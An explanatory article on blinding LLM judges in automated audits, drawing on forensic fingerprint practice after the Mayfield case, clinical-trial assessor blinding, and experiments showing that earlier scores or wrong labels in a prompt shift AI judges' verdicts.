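# Blinded evaluation of AI outputs: what to hide from the judge, and when

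## What it means to blind a judge

Blinding a judge means withholding information that could shift the judge's answer but isn't needed to answer the question. The practice dates back to at least 1784, when a French royal commission tested mesmerism, whose practitioners claimed to charge objects with a "vital fluid". The commission blindfolded its subjects and asked them which objects held the fluid, and they could not tell. Drug trials use blinding too. A doctor who knows which patients took the drug may see an improvement in them that is not there, so the organisers don't tell the doctor until the assessments are in. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used reporting guideline for randomised trials, blinding aims to prevent ascertainment bias (a systematic error in how people assess outcomes), but some trials cannot use it.

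Language models now do a lot of assessment, often of text that other language models wrote. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, attribute this to volume: a deployed system can produce in seconds a few thousand outputs that take expert annotators substantial effort to review. A model that can see the expected number when it reads a report is in much the same position as a doctor in a drug trial who knows which patients took the drug.

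### What the judge receives

In an automated audit, software passes a finished piece of work to a language model that did not write it, and the model reports what is wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes a working system that does this, called CrossAudit. One model writes a set of files, and ordinary code then checks whatever it can. In the setting for scientific work, for instance, every number in a report must cite the file and passage it came from, and the code looks for a match there. A model from a different company also reads the files and returns findings, each graded as blocking or advisory. This second model is a judge, which is a language model, or sometimes a person, that reads an output and reports on it.

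Apart from what it retains from training and what it can fetch with tools, a judge knows only what its prompt contains, and somebody chose those contents. There are always instructions and a text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a long technical guide, lists three common formats: the judge scores a single answer (say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity), picks the better of two answers, or rates an answer against a reference answer, meaning one that the designers take as correct and supply for comparison. For question answering, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) has the last format in symbols:

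v = LLM(q, r, c)

Here q is the question, r the reference answer, c the candidate answer under test, and v the verdict. An ideal judge follows its instructions and relies on the r in its prompt. In this notation, blinding the judge means leaving out one of the arguments or supplying it later.

For checks on summaries, and on systems that look up documents before they answer, the judge is usually also shown the source, the data or document that the text should be faithful to. Kumar and colleagues point out that the standard templates have no slot for other things a judge might need, such as the policy the system was meant to follow or the tools it called. Other material may be included without much thought, such as the author's name in a file header or the verdicts of earlier checks. In one of Dong's studies, the auditor's prompt included the findings of the code checks, so Dong credits the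 auditor's detection rate for certain planted errors to the combined workflow and not to the model alone.

### One sentence, two questions

Suppose a report on a series of test runs contains the sentence "roughly a third of runs failed". The person who prepared the audit has already written down a failure rate of 38%. This is a draft figure, meaning a number or finding that the person preparing the report or the audit wrote down before anyone checked it. The source is a log of the runs, which shows 41 failures in 108 runs, or 38.0%.

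A judge who is given the report, the log and the question "does the text say 38%?" may well say yes, because a third is close to 38%, the log shows 38%, and the question itself supplies the number. The audit then records the "yes" as confirmation that the report gives a failure rate of 38%. But the report doesn't give that figure, and anyone who reads it will come away with about 33%, which would be 36 failed runs instead of 41.

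If the judge can't see the log or the draft figure and is asked what share the text gives, it can only answer "about a third". Comparing that answer with the 38.0% in the log exposes a mismatch. Someone can then decide whether "roughly a third" is a fair way to round 38.0%, and they may decide that it is. When the judge answered "yes" earlier, it made that decision without saying so, although its task was only to read the text.

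The two prompts differ in whether they separate two questions. The reading question is "what does this text say?", and a judge needs only the text to answer it. The support question is "does what the text says agree with the source?" To answer that, the judge needs both the text and the source, and it helps a great deal if the answer to the reading question is already on record.

Before language models did much judging, evaluators had human readers judge whether an output was interpretable separately from whether its source supported it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021) had annotators work in two stages. They first saw a model's output and any preceding conversation, but not the source, and answered whether all of the information in the output was interpretable. They saw the source only if they answered "yes", and then judged whether it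 fully supported the output. To test a summary of a news article, for example, they asked whether it would be accurate to put "according to the news article" in front of it.

Hiding the source keeps readers from using it to fill gaps in the text without noticing. The sentence "he was 25 years old", for example, doesn't specify who "he" is or when he was 25. A reader with a biography of George Harrison open will fill in both and report that the sentence was clear. Rashkin and colleagues first asked annotators whether a text was intelligible, and found it crucial to leave the source out at this stage if annotators were to be strict. That question is narrower than the reading question, which asks what the text claims, but readers who see the source can fill in gaps when answering either one.

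### Anchors and expectations

Psychologists have two names for what may go wrong with "does the text say 38%?", and they come from different experiments.

Anchoring is the tendency of a value seen beforehand, called the anchor, to pull a later estimate toward it. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* recounts the classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. They had no reason to think the number was related to the answer, but the median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65.

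Many later experiments have kept this two-step form. *Anchoring Revisited* gives the example of asking whether the Eiffel Tower is higher or lower than some number of metres, and then how high it is. The comparative question causes the bias because it supplies the anchor. "Does the text say 38%?" has the same structure. The same article reports that the effect does not depend on how motivated or expert the participants are, which is a reason to doubt that an instruction to be careful will remove it.

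Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out or interpret evidence so that it fits what one already believes. Unlike anchoring, which needs only a number, it requires a prior belief. In a 1963 study of how expectations affect observers, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave twelve psychology students sixty rats and told them that some had been bred to be good at mazes and others to be bad at them. The experimenters had actually divided the rats at random. The students still recorded better results for the supposedly "bright" rats, perhaps because they timed the two groups or counted their successes a little differently.

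Attaching the log to the audit prompt could lead a language model into both errors. Seeing the number 38 could pull its reading of the report towards that number, and it could treat the log as a good reason to believe that the report must mean 38%. The findings on humans help an auditor decide where to look for these errors, but only experiments on language models can show whether a model makes them.

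### What to hide, and from which question

An auditor can hide any of five things. Whether to do so depends on the question the judge has to answer.

| Material | Reading question | Support question |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hide: it lets the judge repair a vague or wrong sentence | Show: without it there is nothing to compare |
| Draft figure | Hide: it is a ready-made answer | Hide: the text and the source are enough |
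| Reference answer | Hide | Show only where agreement with the reference is the thing under test |
| Earlier verdicts | Hide | Hide until the judge has recorded its own |
| Authorship | Hide | Hide, unless the author's identity bears on the claim |

A reference answer is easy to withhold when a program can do the final comparison. For general-purpose code, Dong's auditor is given the specification, some visible tests and the program, but not the hidden tests that decide whether the program counts as correct. Authorship is harder to hide because style can reveal it. CrossAudit addresses this by refusing to run an audit if the settings name the same company for the model that wrote the work and the model that audits it. Its premise is that a model reviewing its own company's output has a conflict of interest.

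The example can also be reversed. Suppose the log is a raw record with no total, so someone has to count the failures in the 108 runs. Suppose also that five of the 41 failures were runs that hit a time limit, and that it is debatable whether those are failures. A reader who has already seen "roughly a third" in the report has a motive to leave the five out, because 36 of 108 is exactly a third. Whoever counts should therefore not see the report. Their instructions should still define a failure, since they cannot answer the question without a definition.

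Medical researchers routinely guard against bias in both directions. *Four-Dimensional Flow MRI of Abdominal Veins* used QUADAS-2, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. It rated the risk of bias as high if investigators knew the result of the reference standard (the accepted method of diagnosis) when they interpreted the new test, or knew the result of the new test when they interpreted the reference standard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) build an answer key for medical notes by extracting the facts of a consultation from its transcript without seeing the note. They then compare the note with that list.

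### Withholding, redaction and sequential unmasking

The simplest way to blind a judge is never to show it the material, which works when the judge will not need that material at any stage. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) used a judge model to test how far its results depended on the researchers' hand labels for 900 texts. The judge labelled each text as harmful, harmless or uncertain, each time in a fresh context containing only a fixed rubric and the text. It never saw the researchers' labels, their scores, their experimental results, the paper's claims or its own earlier responses, and it had no external tools to look them up.

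Redaction is used when the judge must see a document that also contains information it should not know. The auditor masks the parts that reveal that information. *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards* (2026) used a judge model to compare pairs of reasoning traces, the written working that a model produces before its answer, from different variants of a system. It labelled the traces only as left and right, and masked the names of the variants and the choices each had predicted. The paper warns that the blinding should not be called fully independent, because the prose can sometimes reveal which variant wrote it and earlier results were known before the audit was expanded.

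A leak is any route by which hidden information still reaches the judge. Wording is one route. A prompt can also withhold every figure but name the file that contains them, which defeats the blinding if the judge can open files. An earlier turn in the same conversation can also reveal hidden information, as can a published answer that the model saw in training.

In sequential unmasking, a procedure from forensic science, the judge records a judgment on the evidence alone before receiving further material in an order the auditor fixed beforehand. In the running example, the judge reads the report and records "about a third". The judge then sees the log, records 41 of 108, and says whether the two agree. The draft figure comes last, if at all. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators followed a short version of this sequence. The method depends on keeping the first answer fixed, since a judge who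 can amend it after seeing the log might as well have seen the log at the start. A person can't unsee the log, but with a language model the auditor can put the reading question and the support question to separate contexts, which keeps the log out of the context used to read the report.

### Two opposite meanings of "blind"

Published work uses "blind" both as praise and to diagnose a problem. In *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026), a study of models that review scientific manuscripts, two grader models rated each review without seeing which model had produced it or under which condition. Two authors also audited 100 of the reviews, blind to the model, the condition and the grader's label. Here, blinding protected the graders and auditors from information that might have biased them.

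Kumar and colleagues use "blind" in nearly the opposite sense. Their "blind judge" is deprived of evidence, because it sees an output without the material the output had to be faithful to, such as the retrieved passages or the source article. Their "informed judge" sees both. The meaning also varies within their study, where the blind judge sees the user's question on some datasets and does not see the task at all on others. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applies the word to the models being tested, not to a judge. In a "blind run", image-reading models take a test again with the images removed and the text unchanged.

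A single study can blind people in both senses. *Methodological Deficits in Diagnostic Research Using '-Omics' Technologies* discusses a trial of a genetic test that identifies where in the body a tumour began. The investigators who interpreted the test did not know the reference diagnosis, and this blinding was necessary. But they also did not know the patient's sex or what the tumour looked like under the microscope, which a clinician would normally know. The reviewers marked the study down for "over blinding".

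The safe habit is to name what is hidden every time. A judge that does not see the source is a source-blind judge, although some papers shorten this to "blind judge". Whether hiding the source helps depends on the question. An auditor wants a source-blind judge for the reading question about the failed runs. On the support question, however, the same judge can assess only plausibility, because "roughly a third of runs failed" reads equally well whether the log records 41 failures or four.

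## How fingerprint examiners came to read the print before seeing the suspect's

Fingerprint examiners face much the same problem as the judge with the log in the example of the failed runs. They must interpret a blurred print from a crime scene, and seeing a suspect's clear print can lead them to expect certain features in it. The crime-scene print corresponds to the report and the suspect's print to the log. In 2004 the FBI's examiners let the clear print guide their reading of the blurred one, and an innocent man spent two weeks in custody.

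### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent the prints to police in other countries through Interpol. On 19 March, the FBI Laboratory declared that one of the prints belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is the fullest account of what went wrong.

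Examiners look mainly for points where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two. An FBI examiner named Green marked seven such points on the print from the bag and ran a computer search through millions of fingerprints. It returned 20 candidates, one of them Mayfield. Green compared the two prints and concluded that they came from the same finger. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed, and an independent expert appointed by the court later agreed too. Then Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

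Green had charted 15 points that the print from the bag seemed to share with Mayfield's. Other FBI examiners later used ten of the 15 to identify Daoud. Those ten points were really in the print, and Mayfield and Daoud happened to have similar features in roughly the same places. The search made such a coincidence more likely, because the program looks for the closest prints whether or not the right one is in the database. The Inspector General counted this resemblance as a major cause of the error, and blinding would not have removed it.

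The remaining five points had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, although his finger had left the print. When the investigators and their three outside consultants considered the print from the bag on its own, they found little or no support for the five points. All five were blurred or ambiguous, and two lay at the outer edge, where a ridge can seem to end only because the print does. None was among the seven points Green had marked before he saw Mayfield's print.

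Green also revised the original seven points after seeing Mayfield's print. He re-marked three splits as endings and one ending as a split, and he moved another point down by one ridge. All five changes brought the reading of the print from the bag closer to Mayfield's. Daoud's print later showed that four of the five original readings had been right.

The Inspector General called this circular reasoning. A match is supposed to rest on features that the examiner finds first in the crime-scene print and then in the suspect's. Green took some features from Mayfield's print, saw them in the blurred crime-scene print, and counted the agreement as evidence that Mayfield had left it. This raised his total from 10 points to 15, but the extra five were not evidence of who had touched the bag. The same happened with finer details such as pores. The unit chief found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive",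 but they do not appear in another impression of Mayfield's finger taken the same day.

The evidence for this diagnosis is indirect. FBI rules did not require Green to write down what he saw before the comparison, and examiners don't usually mark every visible point for a computer search. But he told investigators that he ignored his earlier marking when he compared prints, and it is otherwise hard to explain why he replaced four correct readings with wrong ones that fit Mayfield's print.

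Mayfield's print misled the examiners, and they had to look at it to do their job. The Inspector General determined that they did not know his religion or background when they first identified him, although some later accounts say they knew he was on an FBI watch list. Green had even looked at the two prints in the right order, but this didn't help because he then discarded his first reading.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before any comparison. By 2011, the FBI Laboratory required its examiners to complete and document their analysis before viewing any known print, according to the office's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011).

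### Linear sequential unmasking

Some information can simply stay hidden from an examiner, and some can only come later. Gebharter (2026) discusses a formal test that tells them apart. Let H be the hypothesis that the suspect left the print and E the print itself. A piece of information I is relevant to the examiner's task if it still changes the probability of E once H is settled one way or the other:

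P(E | H, I) ≠ P(E | H), or P(E | not-H, I) ≠ P(E | not-H)

The fact that the print was on a plastic bag is relevant, because a flexible surface distorts prints no matter who touches it. A confession is irrelevant, because once we assume that the suspect left the print, or that he didn't, the confession makes no difference to how the print looks. An examiner therefore never needs to hear about the confession. The suspect's own print is also relevant, since it shows what his finger would leave behind. The examiner must see it at some point, so we can control only the timing.

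Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a fixed order for DNA evidence. Examiners could still revise their first analysis as often as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documentation makes a biased change visible but does not prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, runs as follows:

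1. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene with no reference material in view, and documents what it shows.
2. The examiner states how confident he or she is in each judgment, with a score, a phrase or a colour code.
3. The examiner sees the reference material, such as the suspect's print. Anything else that is relevant but might bias the reading also arrives as late as possible, and only if the examiner needs it.
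4. The examiner compares the two and may revise the first analysis only within limits.

The procedure is "linear" because the examiner reasons from the evidence to the suspect, not the reverse. Dror and colleagues would still allow some revision, since the reference print can alert an examiner to an oversight. They suggest three possible limits. A laboratory could cap changes at a fixed number or at a proportion of the whole analysis. It could let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. Or it could tie the limit to the confidence recorded in step 2, so that an examiner may revise a tentative judgment fairly freely, but changing a confident one requires a blind review by another examiner or is not allowed.

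Stating confidence in each feature also helps the laboratory spot difficult prints early. If an examiner is unsure about many features, several people can assess the print independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's.

Dror and colleagues propose these limits but report no experiment comparing them. The Mayfield case suggests that the choice matters. A rule against deletions would have kept Green's seven original points unchanged, but it would have allowed the five that did not exist, because those were additions. A low enough cap could have stopped both kinds of change. Nobody can say what the confidence rule would have done, because Green never recorded how sure he was of the seven points.

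### The expanded version

Linear sequential unmasking suits comparisons of two patterns. A pathologist or crime-scene investigator often has no suspect's sample to hold back, but still receives information in some order. In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) build on the finding that people can reach different decisions when they get the same information in a different order, and propose choosing that order deliberately.

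*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) defines three criteria for ordering the information an examiner sees. Biasing power is how strongly the information might push the examiner towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on the interpreter's beliefs and feelings. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. Examiners start with the evidence itself, then see the least biasing, most objective and most relevant material before the rest.

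*Operation makalu air crash* applies the criteria to the identification of bodies by their teeth. It puts photographs of the teeth before a dental chart, because a chart is often less objective, and records of fillings and crowns before the history of gum disease, because those records are more relevant. Whoever examines the body should not hear beforehand that the missing person had, say, a gap between the upper front teeth.

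To help laboratories apply the scheme, Quigley-McBride and colleagues rated common kinds of information from 1 to 5. They reversed the scale for two of the criteria so that a high rating is a reason for caution on every criterion.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, for direct comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
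| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect has a verified alibi | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect confessed | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The criteria can conflict. The suspect's sample is highly relevant, which would put it first, but it is also strongly biasing, which would put it last. The rule that the evidence itself always comes first settles this case. For other material, someone has to weigh the criteria against each other, and the experiments on fingerprint experts show that the ratings are only a rough guide for doing so.

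### How much context moves the experts

The high ratings for alibis and confessions are claims about how people respond when they hear of them. One experiment behind these ratings is a small 2006 study by Dror and Charlton, often cited for the finding that experts changed 17% of their own judgments.

Six experienced fingerprint examiners each received eight pairs of prints, without knowing that they had judged the same pairs years before, four as matches and four as non-matches. Four of the eight pairs came with no information about the case. The other four came with information suggesting that the examiner's earlier judgment was wrong. Examiners were told that the suspect had been in police custody at the time of the crime if they had called the pair a match, or that the suspect had confessed if they had called it a non-match.

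That makes 48 judgments, 24 with a story and 24 without. The experts reversed or abandoned four of the 24 with a story, which is the 17%. But they changed two of the 24 without one, or 8%, and chance could easily produce a difference of two judgments.

All four changes followed an alibi. In three, an expert turned an old match into a non-match, and in the fourth, an expert could no longer decide. None of the 12 judgments accompanied by a confession changed, although Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate confessions as more biasing than alibis. They base that rating on studies of handwriting and lie detection. Perhaps examiners give up a match more readily than they declare one. If so, the experiment is poor evidence about the error in the Mayfield case, where examiners declared a false match.

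An experiment with five experts produced a much larger effect. Each saw a pair of prints they had judged a match five years earlier, but now heard that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The Psychologist reported that only one still called it a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. Four of the five judgments changed, far more than the 8% that changed without any story. But the experts had in effect been told the answer, and few examiners work under such strong suggestion.

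Larger effects appear among people who are not fingerprint experts. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a photograph of an unknown offender with three possible matches. The researchers had chosen one of the three at random and given that person a history of similar crimes. Participants thought that person looked more like the offender and more often identified them as the offender, although all three were presumably innocent.

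Yet context does not always influence examiners. Schiffer and Champod (2007) studied the stage before comparison, when examiners list the features of a crime-scene print. Neither information about the case nor the presence of a suspect's print changed how many features the examiners reported. The count can stay the same while the features themselves change, so this result does not rule out what Green did. But it suggests the danger is greater once examiners start to compare, when they have a reason to look for agreement.

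### Blinded assessors in clinical trials

If knowing the expected answer shifts judgments in general, the effect should show up in drug trials, since some don't blind their assessors. Two groups of researchers have looked for it there and reached different conclusions.

*Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) and companion studies collected trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had both judged the same outcome. On average, the unblinded assessors reported larger benefits from the treatment. Both sets of judgments came from the same trial, with the same treatment and procedures, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that the unblinded assessors knew who had received which treatment.

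In *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials*, Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) used meta-analyses, each of which pools several trials of a similar question, to test whether trials without blinding gave more favourable results than trials with it. They found no average difference, whether the people blinded were assessors or patients.

The two findings can both be true. Trials with blinded assessors may also differ from those without them in size, patients or the care taken by their organisers, and these differences can hide an effect of blinding or be mistaken for one. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial avoids this problem, but few trials use both, and those that do may be the ones where somebody already suspected bias. Even if the average effect is near zero, some trials may be biased and others not.

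The comparison within trials is more relevant to deciding what to show a judge, because it shows how the assessment of one outcome changes when the assessor knows more. Moustgaard and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume that every unblinded assessment is inflated, and not to mark such assessments down by a fixed amount.

### What depends on psychology and what on order

*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) traces bias in how people read evidence to the way the brain uses expectations to select and interpret information, often without the person's awareness. Dror argues that willpower does not help, and that experience gives no protection and may make the bias worse. Because his argument is about human cognition, other readers, such as AI judges, need not misread evidence as often or in the same direction.

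A different argument for reading the print first needs no psychology. The weight of a match depends on a ratio:

P(agreement | same finger) / P(agreement | different fingers)

The strength of a match as evidence is the chance of finding that much agreement if the suspect left the print, divided by the chance of finding it if someone else did. When the examiner reads the crime-scene print alone, prints from different fingers will rarely agree on many points, so this ratio is large. An examiner who fills in unclear points from the suspect's print will find agreement whoever left the print. The two chances then become nearly equal, the ratio falls towards one, and the agreement stops being evidence. The same would be true if the examiner were a computer program or a language model.

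If an examiner sees both prints at once, nobody can tell afterwards whether the suspect's print influenced the reading of the other. The investigators ran into this problem when they tried to establish what Green had seen and when. If a reading was recorded before the suspect's print was available, that print cannot have influenced it. This holds for any reader, as long as no information about the suspect's print leaked and the record has not been changed.

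Reading the print first guarantees that the reading came from the print alone, but the reading may still be wrong. Dror and Charlton's experts changed two judgments without any story about the case to sway them, and a blurred print is still hard to read when examined alone. Reading in this order also doesn't show how much the suspect's print would have influenced the examiner if it had been seen first. The experiments above partly answer that question for people. For language models, the influence has to be measured separately, for example by testing how far a number in the prompt pulls a score towards it.

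## What an earlier score in the prompt does to a judge

Some software has a language model rewrite a text until a judge passes it. When a draft fails, the software may include its score in the judge's prompt for the next draft. The builders probably assume that the judge still scores each draft independently. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption at the communications company Infobip in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*.

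### Three prompts for the same text

The judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.0. The texts were summaries, code reviews, pieces of creative writing and answers to factual questions, five of each. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote them to be competent but not exceptional. Each judge scored each text under three prompts:

- The bare prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
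- The revision prompt added that the text was a revision.
- The score prompt added that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and a "prior score".

Eight models each scored the 20 texts 100 times for every combination of the three prompts and four randomness settings. Of these 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score. The repeats make each average precise, but there are only 20 texts, so Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling the texts.

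A program drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99. The range stopped there because a draft that had passed would not come back for another round. Since the prior score had no connection with the text's quality and the text never changed, a judge that assessed only the text should have given the same average score under all three prompts. We couldn't draw this conclusion with genuine earlier scores, because a judge that moved towards an accurate earlier score might become more accurate.

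An auditor who asks for a second opinion wants one that doesn't depend on the first, so for that purpose the shift is a bias. It may still have been reasonable, because the judges were not told that the earlier score was random. A person who hears that a colleague gave an essay 2 out of 5 may reasonably mark it down a little, and perhaps the models did something similar.

### How far the scores moved

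The table shows how each judge's results changed from the bare prompt to the score prompt.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -0.706 | -1.139 to -0.245 | -22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | -0.411 | -0.457 to -0.361 | -14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | -0.269 | -0.326 to -0.221 | -4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | -0.254 | -0.298 to -0.208 | -3.06 |
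| Qwen2.5-7B | -0.233 | -0.324 to -0.150 | -8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | -0.072 | -0.130 to -0.001 | -5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | -0.025 | -0.050 to -0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.009 | -0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B the interval barely excludes zero. The changes in pass rate for the two larger Llama models could easily be due to chance.

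The effect on passes depends on how many scores lie close to 4.0. Gemma-2-9B's average score fell only about a quarter as far as DeepSeek-R1's, but it lost more passes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 22 fewer texts per hundred. A system that used it as a judge with an unrelated earlier score in the prompt would send many acceptable drafts back for another rewrite because of that score.

A model's size is a poor predictor of how much an earlier score will shift its own scores. Among the three Llama models, the smallest shifted most and the middle one least. The commercial models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted more than any of the Llama models.

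Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.047 on average, compared with 0.282 for creative writing, 0.322 for summaries and 0.338 for factual answers. Code being less a matter of taste doesn't easily explain the difference, because the same is true of factual answers, whose scores fell the most.

Many of the texts scored close to 5 under the bare prompt, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. To check whether this could explain the result, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 judge-text pairs with a bare-prompt average of at least 3.0 but below 4.5. The score still fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.227.

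### Does it matter how low the earlier score was?

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, a higher number led to higher estimates. If judges behave the same way, they should give lower scores after seeing a prior score of 1.0 than after seeing one of 3.9.

Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to each possible first digit of its score for a single piece of creative writing, chosen because it had shown a strong effect. Under the bare prompt, the digit 5 had a probability of 92.6% and the digit 4 had 7.4%. Under the score prompt, practically all the probability went to 4, with almost no difference between prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The average score fell from 5.00 under the bare prompt to 4.80 under the revision prompt alone and 4.36 under the score prompt.

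Adding the extra lines to the prompt appears to lower the score by about the same amount whatever number they contain, rather than pulling it toward that number. If that were generally true, even a nearly correct earlier score would do harm.

However, GPT-4.1 behaved differently on another text, a summary about relativity. Its score rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the prior score, so it scored the summary nearly 0.8 points higher after a prior score of 3.9 than after one of 1.0. This is much closer to ordinary anchoring. Of the three Llama models, only the smallest showed even a weak version of the switch. The switch is therefore well documented for one model and one text, and an auditor shouldn't count on it elsewhere.

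The experiment also does not prove that the prior score itself lowers the judge's scores, because the score prompt adds both an attempt number and a prior score to the revision prompt. To separate the two effects, Kapetanovic and colleagues would have needed to test a prompt with the same layout but an irrelevant number in place of the score, which they did not do.

### When the earlier verdict is a wrong label

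A half-point shift on texts of middling quality is hard to call an error, since nobody knows the right score. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 441 cases that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The cases came from a system that checks messaging campaigns against rules. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had chosen the right label for about half of them, and GPT-4.1 then judged the cases again.

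Llama-3-8B had mislabelled 222 cases. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of these under the bare prompt and 22.97% when told only that this was a revision. When the prompt also contained the wrong label, it corrected 11.26%, which is 25 cases, or nearly half as many as the 48 it corrected under the bare prompt. These were hard cases, and GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label about 66% of the time without seeing it and about 82% of the time when the prompt included it.

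The other 219 cases already had the right label. For these, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly under the bare prompt, it switched 17 (10.18%) to the wrong label it had been shown.

Mentioning a revision did not reduce corrections, so the wrong label probably caused most of the drop in corrections, although this prompt also added an attempt number. The results come from one model and one company's data.

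### Where anchoring arises inside a model

Researchers have studied anchoring in language models mostly with general-knowledge questions. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions for *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. Some had the same two steps as the Eiffel Tower example, first whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. The rest began with an irrelevant sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican.

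For the higher-or-lower questions, they measured the strength of the effect with an index from psychology:

index = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved apart as far as the anchors did. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if its index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant, and they used a similar test for the irrelevant numbers. By these rules, the 11 models they tested were anchored on 22% to 61% of the questions.

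Huang and colleagues then looked inside Llama-3.1-8B with activation patching. They disrupted the model's processing of a prompt, then restored the original internal values at one word and one layer at a time to see which restorations brought back the original answer. The words "higher" and "lower" and the anchor itself mattered mainly in the early layers. They concluded that anchoring is shallow, in that it acts before the model has worked out much of what the prompt means. But they traced only ten questions in one model.

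*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) added the kind of control that the judging experiment lacked, comparing each prompt with a copy in which a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number. In Llama models the effect again depended mostly on earlier layers, but in Qwen models it depended on middle and later ones. About two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high anchors. So anchoring seems to follow a definite route through each model, but the route varies between models.

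Huang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B anchored on about 35% of their general-knowledge questions, but in the research on judges it was the only model with no clear shift. A model's susceptibility on general-knowledge questions is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave as a judge.

### Telling the judge to ignore the score

The simplest remedy would be a sentence in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two on GPT-4.1: an instruction to analyse the text criterion by criterion before scoring it, and a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and anything about revisions.

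On the summary about relativity, neither step-by-step analysis nor the warning reduced the drop in scores. The score prompt lowered the average by 0.43 with no remedy, by 0.63 with step-by-step analysis and by 0.46 with the warning. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but the drop remained, so anyone comparing only low and high prior scores would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

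The warning did better on the compliance labels. Among the cases with a correct original label, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.43% with or without a wrong label in the prompt, although a loss of up to five points is within the margin of error. It switched 7 of 163 correct judgments (4.29%) to the wrong label. But among the cases that Llama-3-8B had mislabelled, the wrong label reduced corrections from 29.73% to 22.52% despite the warning. With step-by-step analysis, accuracy on the correctly labelled cases fell by 5.48 points, and GPT-4.1 switched 20 of 149 correct judgments.

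Earlier work found similar results. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tried step-by-step reasoning, reflection and instructions to ignore the anchor on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and none worked well. In Huang and colleagues' tests, asking Llama-3.1-8B to think carefully raised the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 36.8%.

The evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is mixed. They were the least anchored models in Huang and colleagues' study, but they also differed from the others in other ways. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a closer comparison. It switched reasoning on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and paired two other reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same family. Reasoning brought no reliable improvement across six biases, and anchoring was the only one that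 went in the same direction as it does in people. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but five questions are too few to be conclusive.

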